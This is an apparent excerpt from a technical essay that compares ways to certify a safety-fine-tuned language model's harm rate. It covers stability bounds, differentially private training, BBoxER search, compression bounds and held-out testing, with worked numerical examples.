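One pair of runs is also weak evidence about the effect of one training example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues report that the randomness of a single run masks that effect, which is why they used 400 models. Fixing the seed removes the randomness but leaves training sensitive to small changes. If almost any small change alters the course of training, swapping a prompt about forgery may change the response to a prompt about explosives for reasons unrelated to the content of either. Such accidental changes tend to cancel in an average over seeds, so ε_stab could be small even when every pair of runs diverges,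 but a guarantee for one seed has to include them in full.

### What a valid test would cost

A statistical test might still certify stability with a known chance of error. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) works out the limits of tests that treat the training algorithm as a black box. The tester may run the algorithm on any data, real or invented, and examine the resulting models' predictions, but may not use knowledge of how the algorithm works.

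Here, an algorithm is stable if, with all examples drawn from a distribution P, the probability is at most q that leaving out one of n training examples changes the prediction on a new example by more than a chosen amount. A valid test must pass an unstable algorithm with probability at most δ, for any such algorithm and any P.

The obvious test is to divide the available data into separate sets of n examples, train on each set with and without one example, and count how often the prediction on a fresh example changes too much. Kim and Barber prove that more elaborate tests can hardly improve on this. If there is enough data for κ separate sets and the true share of large changes is q*, the probability that a stable algorithm passes is at most

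δ × ((1 − q*)/(1 − q))^κ.

Suppose δ = 0.05 and q = 0.05. If the developer trains on all the available data, κ is 1 and a perfectly stable algorithm (q* = 0) passes with probability at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. An unstable algorithm may pass up to 5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes stable algorithms from unstable ones.

The limit exists because some algorithms are unstable only on training data that the test is unlikely to try. For any stable algorithm, there is a nearly identical one that produces a corrupted model if its training data include one particular example. A tester who never tries that example gets the same results from both. A valid test passes the unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass the stable one much more often.

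Kim and Barber's proof applies only when there are infinitely many possible examples. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to finite sets of possible examples, such as the set of prompts of limited length. It also accounts for limited computation, by considering algorithms that misbehave only for certain random seeds. This gives a second limit with the same formula, except that κ is now the number of full training runs. For the perfectly stable algorithm to pass with 80% probability, (1/0.95)^κ must reach 16, which takes about 54 runs.

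A developer could probably carry out 54 fine-tuning runs. But the limit on data still applies, because no developer can search through a substantial share of all possible prompts. The test would therefore need about 54 separate sets of 10,000 prompts, or 540,000 in total, to certify training on 10,000. A developer with that many spare prompts could test the finished model on them instead.

SGD is not really a black box, and nobody expects ordinary training code to contain such a trap, so a test that used knowledge of the code might need fewer runs. But any certificate from such a test would depend on assumptions about training, and the assumptions available for deep networks are limits such as L and β, which the developer could not establish. Restricting the algorithm to linear models would not help much either. Kim and Barber show that testing remains about as hard, because the difficulty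 comes from the algorithm rather than the models it produces.

Passing the test would also not be enough to certify generalisation, because this definition of stability does not limit the gap between training risk and population risk. The earlier example, an algorithm that refuses exactly its training prompts and complies with everything else, has a generalisation gap close to 1. It is still perfectly stable by this definition, because leaving out one prompt almost never changes its response to a new one. The definition is useful for methods that test each example on a model trained without it. Uniform stability does limit the gap, but Kim and Barber call it "unsuitable as a target for statistical inference" because it covers every possible data set.

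### Averaging over the data

One response, already mentioned for non-convex losses, is to average over data that P actually produces. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define on-average stability as

the largest value over positions i of E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z)],

where S is a random training set and z is the random new prompt that replaces prompt i in S⁽ⁱ⁾. The strange training set with one Zulu request hardly counts any more, because it almost never occurs. The expected generalisation gap is still at most this quantity.

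Their bounds depend on where training starts. For a smooth convex loss, one pass over the data and steps of c/√t, the bound is of order

√(c × (R(w₁) − R*)) × T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n.

Here R(w₁) is the risk at the starting point, R* is the lowest achievable risk, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient across prompts. The comparable worst-case bound is of order √T/n. With T = n = 10,000, √T/n is 0.01 and T^(1/4)/n is 0.001, so the bound could be much tighter if R(w₁) is close to R* and the gradients for different prompts are similar. Safety training usually starts from a model that still needs to learn to refuse, so R(w₁) is unlikely to be close to R*.

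The average curvature that helps to replace β in their non-convex bound is much easier to measure than β, because the developer can estimate it at the starting point by sampling prompts. But the bound also depends on another worst-case constant, which limits how fast the curvature changes. The bound applies to a single pass, leaves some factors unspecified and requires even smaller steps than the later restatement of the result. With β = 10, L = 1 and 10,000 steps, SGD can move the parameters by only about 0.00007 in total, which is very unlikely to teach a model to refuse.

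The developer could also measure average stability directly instead of using a formula. If the average also covers the positions in the training set, it equals the expected gap exactly, by the proof of the first stability theorem. Each term compares two losses on the same fresh prompt. The first is the loss of the original model, which did not train on that prompt. Averaging this loss over fresh prompts from P already gives an estimate of the population risk. The second is the loss of a model that trained on the fresh prompt in place of an original one. Measuring it requires a new training run for every prompt and only helps estimate the training risk, which the developer can measure directly on the original model. Average stability therefore can't replace held-out data, because measuring it includes an ordinary held-out test.

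Removing examples instead of replacing them requires no extra prompts. Feldman shows that average memorisation equals the expected error on a new example after training on n − 1 examples, minus the expected training error on n examples. (The printed lemma has the sign reversed.) To measure average memorisation, the developer trains without each prompt in turn and tests the resulting model on the missing prompt. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard form of held-out testing. It takes 10,000 extra training runs in the running example, and it estimates the average performance of the training procedure rather than the performance of the deployed model.

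In the news-article models of Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, average memorisation was far below the maximum. The models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly on their training articles and 31.1% on validation articles, a gap of 16.5 percentage points, so average memorisation must have been about 0.165. The article in capital letters scored 0.65. Even a perfect measurement of ε_stab would therefore have overstated the gap by a factor of about four or more.

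The average is also tied to P, so it gives up even the limited statement that uniform stability makes about jailbreaks.

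## Changing the training so that the bound says something

A developer who fine-tunes a whole language model in the ordinary way can neither compute a small bound on ε_stab nor establish one by experiment. The remaining option is to choose a training method whose generalisation gap is easy to bound, and to accept worse performance or narrower scope.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

The strongly convex theorem has the best bound of the three for SGD, and a small harm classifier can meet all its conditions. The developer leaves the language model unchanged, runs each prompt through it, and records a vector of its internal activations, φ, scaled to length 1. The classifier has one weight vector w and labels a prompt harmful if w·φ is positive. It needs harmless examples too, so suppose that half of the 10,000 training prompts are now harmless. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y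 = −1 for harmless ones, the training objective on one prompt is

ln(1 + exp(−y w·φ)) + (μ/2) × ‖w‖².

The first term is the log loss (or logistic loss), which is convex in w. The second is the penalty that makes the objective strongly convex.

The bound is 2L²/(μn), and here the developer can calculate L exactly. The gradient of the log loss has length at most 1, because φ has length 1. The gradient of the penalty has length μ‖w‖, so the developer also needs a limit on ‖w‖. At w = 0 the objective equals ln 2, or 0.693. The best w can't do worse than that, so its penalty is at most 0.693, which for μ = 0.01 means that ‖w‖ is at most 11.8. Hardt and colleagues use the same argument to choose the region that confines the parameters during training. Within it, the penalty's gradient is at most 0.118, so L = 1.118 and

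ε_stab ≤ 2 × 1.118²/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.025.

This holds for any number of steps. The smoothness constant is at most 0.26, so the theorem allows step sizes up to 3.8. The restriction on step size that makes the non-convex bound useless therefore does not limit training in practice here.

The 0.025 limits the gap in log loss, but a developer wants an error rate. When the classifier gets a label wrong, y w·φ is zero or negative, so the log loss is at least 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the log loss divided by 0.693, which turns the gap of 0.025 into 0.036. But the training log loss must also be divided by 0.693, and the penalty keeps that loss high by keeping the weights small. Suppose every training prompt's features have a component of 0.3 along one direction, on the correct side, and the rest of the features are unrelated to the label. The trained classifier then gets every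 training prompt right with a score y w·φ of about 1.56, but its log loss is still 0.19. The certified upper limit on the error rate is (0.19 + 0.025)/0.693, or 31%.

A different loss avoids most of this waste. Let the ramp loss be 1 for a wrong label, fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1, and stay at 0 above that. It is never smaller than the error, and two classifiers' ramp losses differ by at most the distance between their weight vectors. The strongly convex proof limits the expected distance to 2L/(μn) = 0.022, so

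average error rate on new prompts ≤ share of training prompts scoring below 1 + 0.022.

In the example no training prompt scores below 1, and the bound is 2.2%.

That is an average over training sets. To certify one classifier, the developer can solve for the exact minimum, which doesn't depend on the random seed and satisfies the same limit on distance. At δ = 0.05, the squared-gap conversion then gives 0.40 for 10,000 prompts, which is poor, and 0.045 for 100,000, which is useful.

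The certificate covers only the classifier's labels, not what the language model writes, and the model's own refusals are as reliable as before. The developer can get some control over responses by refusing every prompt that the classifier flags. The harm rate on harmful prompts is then at most the share of them that the classifier misses. If half of the prompts in P are harmful, a classifier with an overall error rate of 4.5% could miss up to 9% of the harmful ones, and a larger share if harmful prompts are rarer.

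The developer must also not have fine-tuned the language model on the same prompts, since replacing a prompt would then change the features too. A deployed system could use such a classifier if it were trained on a fresh set of prompts. Its main weakness is that it can separate harmful from harmless prompts only if a flat boundary in the space of frozen features separates them.

### Differentially private training

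Differential privacy protects the people whose data a model trains on, by ensuring that no single record has much effect on the result. That is very close to uniform stability, and it applies to the whole language model. In the definition restated by Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, a randomised training method A is private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

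P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in O) + δ_p.

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is separate from ε_stab. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The slack δ_p is usually tiny, and is zero under pure ε-privacy.

Whatever anyone computes from a private model is equally private, including a response sampled from it. So O can be the event that the trained model gives a harmful response to some prompt z. Let p be the probability of this event after training on S, and p′ the probability after training on S′. Applying pure privacy to the event and to its opposite gives

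p ≤ e^ε × p′ and 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε × (1 − p).

The difference p − p′ is largest when both are equalities, which happens at p′ = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Therefore

ε_stab ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

Neither L nor β appears, and the loss can be the harm rate itself, however irregular its dependence on the parameters.

The tanh formula is wasteful when harm is rare, because its worst case has p and p′ on either side of one half. Going back to the swap argument and using p ≤ e^ε × p′ directly gives a multiplicative bound:

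expected harm rate on new prompts ≤ e^ε × expected harm rate on training prompts.

The table applies both bounds to a model with an expected training harm rate of 1%.

| Privacy budget ε | tanh(ε/2) | Harm rate bound from tanh | Multiplicative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 47% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 77% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 97% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 100% | 100% |

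A budget of 1 looks nearly useless in the second column and quite good in the last. The budget has to be below about 3.7 to beat the 40% harm rate before training.

These figures are averages over seeds, and privacy offers no easy way to get a bound for a single seed. The noise that makes training private is part of the seed, and once it is fixed, two runs can diverge just as they can without privacy. Markov's inequality still bounds the harm rate of a single model, but at δ = 0.05 it turns 2.7% into 54% and 1.1% into 22%, so only the smallest privacy budget in the table gives a bound below the starting rate.

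A developer also has to check which change to the training set the privacy budget ε covers. Some privacy software defines ε for adding or removing one record, so swapping one record for another uses 2ε. If the prompts come in groups of fifty rewordings, the swap argument has to replace a whole group, and a budget of ε per swap becomes 50ε.

The standard method is DP-SGD, which clips the gradient of each example and adds random noise. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds a private version of AdamW and applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of responses with one marked as better. The privacy budget in that method is inversely proportional to the amount of noise, so reducing the budget from 8 to 1 takes about eight times as much noise.

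Even a budget of 8 can remove much of the gain from fine-tuning. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Five passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised test accuracy by 7.88 percentage points and two passes by 3.79, while private AdamW with ε = 8 raised it by 2.05. The private run therefore lost about three quarters of the best gain, and its stability guarantee was 0.999. Noise may harm refusal less than it harms arithmetic, since all the training data in the running example pushes the model towards the same kind of response, but a mathematics score doesn't measure that.

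Jiang and colleagues report much smaller losses, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their method hides only which of two responses an annotator preferred. It treats the prompt and the responses as public, so they can add noise along a single direction for each example, determined by the text. They argue that full privacy wastes noise on text that is not sensitive, but a stability certificate needs that noise because the theorem concerns replacing the entire example, including its text. Preference privacy does not limit the effect of replacing one prompt with another.

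DP-SGD is also hard to run on large models because it clips each example's gradient separately. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single example's gradient takes more than 100 GB of memory for a model with over 30 billion parameters, and large-scale training software splits gradients across many processors without ever assembling one example's gradient in one place. Private training of a deployed model looks feasible at privacy budgets too large for the certificate to guarantee anything, but the evidence here doesn't establish that the model would still learn enough at a budget of 1 or below, where the certificate starts to be informative.

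### Reinforcement learning on fixed features

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* gets a stability bound for reinforcement learning by simplifying the model. Each prompt x and response a has a fixed feature vector φ(x, a), and the true reward is a linear function of it, θ*·φ(x, a). The trained model reweights the responses of a reference model:

probability of a given x ∝ reference probability × exp(θ·φ(x, a)).

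Training adjusts θ to increase the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the true rewards rather than a separate reward model, which could be wrong.

The main assumption is feature coverage. Let V_S be the covariance matrix of the features, averaged over the training prompts. It records the directions in which the features of different responses vary. The paper assumes that every feature vector can be written as

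φ(x, a) = V_S b + r,

where b is some vector and the remainder r has length of order 1/n at most. In other words, once there are enough training prompts, no response to any prompt has a substantial feature that training never touched. Under this assumption, the fully trained model has stability of order 1/√n, and the number of features does not appear in the rate.

Longer training worsens the convex and non-convex bounds for SGD, but it improves this one. The gradient of the training objective is

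V_S(θ) × (θ* − θ),

so training on any set of prompts pulls θ towards the same target, θ*. Swapping a prompt changes which directions get pulled, and how strongly, but not where they are pulled to. When the gradient is close to zero, θ agrees with θ* in every direction that the prompts cover. Two long runs on neighbouring training sets therefore end up with nearly the same behaviour, even if their parameters differ in directions that hardly affect any response. Short runs may stop at different distances from the target.

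The agreement depends on exact rewards. If people supplied the rewards and sometimes made mistakes, each training set would have a slightly different target, and longer training would bring each run closer to its own target.

The bound improves slowly as the number of steps T grows. For stochastic updates it is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), with unspecified constants. Ignoring the constants, 30,000 steps and 10,000 prompts give a first term of 0.28 and a second of 0.01. Reducing the first term to 0.01 would take n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶. The theorem covers the point in the run where the full gradient is smallest, and to find it the developer has to compute the gradient over all the prompts at every step.

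The missing constants could be very large. They contain the smallest positive eigenvalues of V_S, which measure how much the features vary in the least-covered direction. Rare kinds of request would leave some directions in which only one of the 10,000 prompts has any variation. If features have length at most 1, the eigenvalue for such a direction is at most 1/10,000. Two such eigenvalues appear in the denominator of the bound for fully trained models, which can multiply the bound by 100 million, while dividing by n reduces it by a factor of only 10,000.

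Feature coverage is close to what a developer would want to prove. It has to hold for every training set, but a set of 10,000 near-copies of one request might not cover the features of other requests. It also has to hold for every prompt, which assumes that no new request has features unlike anything in training.

The paper tests the theory on artificial feature vectors rather than a language model. In the main simulations, the features span 24 or 32 dimensions, each prompt has two possible responses, and there are 7 to 22 training prompts. The shortfall from the best possible reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as predicted. To ensure convergence, the stochastic version ran for 10n⁴ steps, or about 2.3 million for 22 prompts. A further simulation, in 14 dimensions, confirmed that the shortfall decreases as training continues. These results support the algebra, but they can't show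 whether a language model's features satisfy the coverage assumption. The paper warns that if the linear model is wrong, using the guarantees in safety-critical settings could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

In practice, developers usually learn the reward or preference model from human comparisons, and that step has its own stability. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a model trained on learned preferences inherits the stability of the preference model, up to a factor. They note that regularised convex methods can reach stability of order 1/n, but argue that deep preference models trained by stochastic gradient methods typically reach only 1/√n. At that rate, the high-probability bound from the 2002 conversion does not shrink as n grows, so they use the later conversion by Bousquet and colleagues,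 which still gives a gap of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The bound may shrink even more slowly than 1/√n. Horwitz and colleagues cite Hardt and colleagues for that rate, and the non-convex theorem does give it if the number of passes is fixed and βc = 1. If βc = 10, the same theorem gives n^(−1/11), which is 0.43 for 10,000 examples, before multiplying by any constants.

The factor is a bigger problem for text because it grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. For responses of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that square root is about 10⁷⁰⁵. The theorem can be useful when the model chooses from a short list of candidates, but not when it writes freely.

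Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned real language models on a public safety dataset, using low-rank adapters and an objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, their best version gave responses that were both preferred to an opponent's and safer 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a similar model trained on the average outcome. They measured this on held-out prompts and did not use the stability theorem to establish it. A deployed model could be trained with their method, but the bound would not apply to it.

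### Letting only a few bits through

Labiad and colleagues limit how much information about the training data can reach the model. Their method, BBoxER, uses no gradients. A search algorithm proposes a small random change to the model, and the developer runs the changed model on the whole training set. The only feedback to the algorithm is whether the changed model did better than an earlier candidate. After a fixed number of comparisons, b, the algorithm returns its estimate of the best change. Because the method needs only a score, a developer could use the harm rate and wouldn't have to connect it to cross-entropy.

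The bound comes from counting. Fix the seed before drawing any prompts. The first candidate is then fixed, the second depends on at most one yes-or-no answer, and so on, so the whole search is a tree with at most 2^b possible final models. Each of these models exists on paper before anyone has seen the data. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality says that its harm rates on n random prompts and on P differ by more than g with probability at most 2 × exp(−2ng²). Adding up the failure probabilities of all 2^b models and setting the total equal to δ gives

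gap ≤ √((b × ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

This bound holds for the one model that the developer trained, with one seed, however many parameters it has. The table compares the bound, calculated at δ = 0.05, with the gains that Labiad and colleagues report on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems. In these runs they changed only the normalisation layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 266,000 parameters.

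| Comparisons b | Gap for 10,000 prompts | Gap for 7,473 problems | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.15 points |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.97 points |
| 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.87 points |

All the gaps are far below 1, so the bound is not vacuous by the usual test. But at 150 comparisons the gap is 8.5 percentage points and the model improved by only 0.15, so the certificate can't confirm that training helped. The true gaps may also be larger, because the search method in these runs ranks groups of candidates, which can use more than one bit per evaluation.

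The paper's best run gained 7.12 points from 300 comparisons split among three parallel searches. By the paper's formula, splitting reduces the information to about 102 bits, which gives a gap of 7.0 points. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes an algorithm in which the three searches share half the budget and the winner continues with the rest. That would use about 202 bits and make the gap 9.8 points.

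The paper's numerical examples also set δ to 1/2, which is too lenient for a safety certificate. At δ = 0.05, 10,000 prompts allow only 20 comparisons if the gap is to stay within 3 percentage points.

In the running example, the bound would certify an improvement from 150 comparisons if they lowered the harm rate on the training prompts from 40% to below about 33%. The experiments don't settle whether 150 yes-or-no answers can do that, because they measure reasoning rather than refusals. In those experiments, each comparison took about 30 seconds on 16 A100 processors, so 150 would take about 75 minutes. Scores on unrelated tests such as HellaSwag barely changed.

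This is a compression bound, and the method need not be uniformly stable. If two candidates are almost tied on some training set, swapping one prompt can reverse the comparison and change the rest of the search. Labiad and colleagues give a stability estimate for random training sets, in which the chance that one changed example alters the final model is at most 3b/√(2πn). With b = 150 comparisons and n = 10,000 prompts, this comes to 1.8. Because that is greater than 1, the stability bound is vacuous for this training run, although the compression bound is informative.

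A developer could use BBoxER on a deployed model as a last step after ordinary safety fine-tuning, as Labiad and colleagues suggest. The bound then covers the final model, including the effects of earlier training, provided that the 10,000 prompts in the search played no part in that training. With b = 0 the search changes nothing, and the formula gives a gap of 0.014, which is the margin of error of a test on 10,000 held-out prompts. Each comparison used to improve the model widens that margin.

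## Comparing stability bounds with test sets and compression bounds

A developer can certify a finished model without a theory of training by testing it on prompts from P that played no part in training. The result has the same form as a stability certificate: with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm rate on new prompts from P is below a stated number.

### Testing on held-out prompts

Suppose the developer draws m fresh prompts from P, samples one response to each and has the judge label it. Each prompt then works like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "harmful" with probability p, the model's harm rate. Some prompts are much riskier than others, but this makes no difference, because each toss includes the random draw of the prompt. The number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of seeing k or fewer is

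the sum over j from 0 to k of (m choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m−j).

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) sets the upper limit at the largest p for which this probability is at least δ. If the true harm rate were any higher, a result this good would occur with probability below δ.

With no harmful responses, only the term for j = 0 remains. Setting (1 − p)^m equal to δ gives

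p = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is at most ln(1/δ)/m.

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. If a model has no failures in 1,000 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is therefore about 0.3%, and with 10,000 prompts it is about 0.03%. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, the optimiser or the curvature of the loss.

The limit stays low even if the test finds a few failures. With 10 harmful responses in 1,000 it is 1.7%, and with 100 in 10,000 it is 1.2%. Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers losses other than 0 or 1, would give 2.2% in the second case. The exact calculation gives a lower limit because it takes into account that the measured failure rate varies less from sample to sample when failures are rare than when they occur half the time. Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" and warns against the common shortcut of treating the error rate as normally distributed.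 After a test with no failures, that shortcut gives a margin of error of zero, however few prompts the test contained.

If the developer samples several responses to each prompt, the binomial formula doesn't apply, because responses to the same prompt are not independent draws from P. A slightly looser formula, the Chernoff bound, applies to the average for each prompt. Extra responses can't replace extra prompts, so certifying a harm rate below one in a million would still take about three million independent prompts without a failure.

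### Reuse, contamination and the judge

The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the model before seeing the test prompts. Suppose instead that the developer tests up to twenty models, one after another, on the same 1,000 prompts and releases the first that has no failures. Dividing δ by twenty makes the certificate valid again and raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.6%. This works only if the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that the model failed. Dividing δ by any number does not make the certificate valid if the developer reads the failed prompts and trains the next model to refuse them, because the test set is then training data.

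Contamination has a similar effect. If 900 of the 1,000 test prompts also occur in the training data, perhaps reworded, the model may refuse those 900 because it trained on them. Only 100 prompts are then informative, and the limit is 3%. Rewordings within the test set also reduce its effective size. If the 1,000 prompts are fifty wordings each of twenty requests, the limit is 14%.

The judge's mistakes can outweigh the statistical error. In the earlier example, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A perfectly safe model would get about 20 flags in 1,000 responses, which gives an upper limit of 2.9% on the flagged rate. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a limit of 1.0% on the true rate, compared with 0.3% for a perfect judge. With 10,000 prompts, the corrected limit is 0.28%, compared with 0.03%. Both corrections assume that the developer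 knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the judge really flags 1.5% of harmless responses instead of 2%, the corrected limit is too low by nearly 0.6 percentage points, about twice the 0.28% limit from the larger test.

A developer could also certify the judge. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) prove bounds on how often a safety judge mislabels pairs of prompts and responses. If a judge mislabels at most 5% of pairs, the true harm rate is at most the judged rate plus 5 percentage points. That margin is far too wide for a model with a harm rate below 1%. The certificate also holds only if the model writing the responses, its sampling method, its system prompt and the mix of prompts all stay the same. Another round of safety fine-tuning changes the responses, so the developer would have to certify the judge again.

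A simple remedy for all these problems except the judge's errors is to collect new independent prompts and use them once. The judge's errors also affect stability bounds, which need independent prompts too.

### What a bound from the training data could add

A bound that uses only the training data lets the developer train on every prompt. In the running example, holding out 1,000 prompts leaves 9,000 for training. If the developer then retrains on all 10,000, the test result does not apply to the retrained model.

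Training on all the data, instead of withholding some for a test, should matter most when data are scarce. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong and colleagues (2021) examined the case of about 30 examples, where withholding some hurts training badly. They used artificial classification tasks simple enough to search numerically for the best possible bound in the PAC-Bayes family, which includes compression bounds. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound for a test set, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees. With 10,000 prompts, the case for avoiding a test is weaker, because training on 9,000 of them is unlikely to be much worse than training on all of them.

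A training-data bound might also explain why a method generalises. A test measures one finished model and gives little indication of how the next one will behave. A good bound would predict which changes to training make the gap smaller. For example, Lamb and colleagues found that the strength of their certificates depended more on the size of the update than on the size of the underlying model. This is partly because the formula includes update size but not model size. The result is still informative because very small updates were enough to train their judges well.

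### Compression bounds

The search method in the previous section limits the number of possible final models by allowing only b yes-or-no comparisons. Compression bounds apply the same counting argument to ordinary training. The developer trains the model by any method, then describes the change to its parameters in as few bits as possible. If the description takes C bits, the finished model is one of a limited number that C bits can describe.

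The proof again starts from Hoeffding's inequality, but it gives each possible update its own share of the allowed failure probability, δ × 2^(−C), so updates with short descriptions get larger shares. The shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting Hoeffding's limit for a gap in one direction, exp(−2ng²), equal to an update's share and solving for g gives

gap ≤ √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

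A language model's responses are random, so the gap has to include the error from sampling them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a version for s sampled responses per prompt:

gap ≤ (1 + 1/√s) × √((C × ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

The term 2 ln C covers the cost of marking where the description ends. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and s = 64,

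100 bits: 1.125 × √((69 + 9 + 4)/20,000) = 0.07

10,000 bits: 1.125 × √((6,931 + 18 + 4)/20,000) = 0.66.

If the training harm rate is 1%, the certificate for the 100-bit update is about 8%. The certificate for the 10,000-bit update is 67%, which is higher than the 40% before training. For comparison, one million parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits.

The developer can get a tighter bound by using the binomial formula. The training prompts serve as the test set, with one sampled response each, and δ × 2^(−C) replaces δ. If 100 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, the certified harm rate is 2.8% for a 100-bit update and 53% for a 10,000-bit update. An ordinary test on fresh prompts is the case C = 0, which gives 1.2%.

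These bounds don't need L, β or any limit on the step size, because they hold however the developer found the update. But they require the pretrained model and the method of description to be independent of the training prompts. If the prompts were already in the pretraining data, the bound fails, just as a contaminated test does.

### A compressed update from reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues applied their bound to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against tests.

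The distribution from which a response is sampled depends on the model, so the proof replaces the usual way of sampling a token with an equivalent one. The new method draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds these numbers to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total. Each token keeps exactly the same probability of being picked. Because the random numbers do not depend on the model, the proof can treat them as part of the data. Once the prompt and the random numbers are fixed, each possible update gives exactly one response, so the counting argument applies.

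Their training method has three stages:

1. They train a teacher with an ordinary low-rank adapter (of rank 64), which is free to learn well because its size never enters the bound.
2. They train a student, starting again from the original model, with a much smaller adapter. The student writes its own responses and the teacher provides feedback on every token. The student has only 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
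3. They round those numbers to five possible values and compress the result.

The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. Each total includes 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits to record which of ten rounding schemes gave the best bound. Without those 4 bits, the bound would not account for choosing the best of the ten schemes.

| Domain | Training prompts available | Update size (bits) |
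|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 |
| Database queries (text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 |

In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, at δ = 0.05. It was also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the certificates prove that training helped. A safety certificate would have to pass this second, stricter test. About 2.2 points of each gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy came from scoring a random 4,096 prompts, for practical reasons, instead of the whole set.

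The method reduces performance somewhat, with the students keeping 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. Ordinary low-rank adapters gave much weaker bounds. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, every bound for the four-billion-parameter model was vacuous. With a two-billion-parameter model, the bound for a rank-1 adapter guaranteed accuracy slightly better than random guessing but below that of the untrained model.

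Holding out less than 1% of the general-knowledge prompts for testing would still have given a tighter guarantee, and it could have covered the more accurate teacher. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for prompts not used in training, and this bound has no term for the size of the update. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 responses to each, its margin is 2.4 points.

### What a safety version would need

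The main obstacle to repeating this result for refusals is the amount of data needed. With 10,000 prompts, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.39 to 0.59 for updates of 3,426 to 7,987 bits. Lowering it to 0.03 would take about 1.7 million independent harmful prompts, even for the smallest update. If the training harm rate is 1%, the binomial version of the bound needs only about 144,000 prompts to certify a harm rate of at most 4% on unseen prompts.

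Shrinking the update is more promising, because a 100-bit update would need about 4,800 prompts for the same 4% certificate. Lamb and colleagues show that a useful update can be this small. In one setting for Llama Guard 3, a safety judge with eight billion parameters, they trained a single number in each of its 32 layers and rounded it to two bits, for a total of 64 bits. Rounded numbers are usually stored with a 16-bit scale for each layer, which would have added 512 bits. They used one scale for the whole network instead, which brought the total to 80 bits. Across five judge models and four collections of safety data, this method gave the tightest certificates in every comparison.

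In the running example, an 80-bit update to a language model's refusals would have a certified harm rate of 2.6% if its training harm rate were 1%. We don't know whether 80 bits are enough to reach a 1% training harm rate. Lamb and colleagues started from models that were already capable judges and only adapted them to new guidelines. Their judges also produce a single label, whereas the model in the running example initially gives harmful responses to 40% of prompts and has to change how it writes. However, every target in safety training is a refusal, which may be simpler to describe than skill at mathematics.

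The developer would also need a fixed automatic judge to replace the program that checks answers, and would have to deploy the model with the compressed update. A separate check for refusals of harmless requests would be especially important here, because an update that makes the model refuse everything might take very few bits to encode.

### Other bounds for language models

Several other methods give informative bounds for language models, but they differ in which model they cover.

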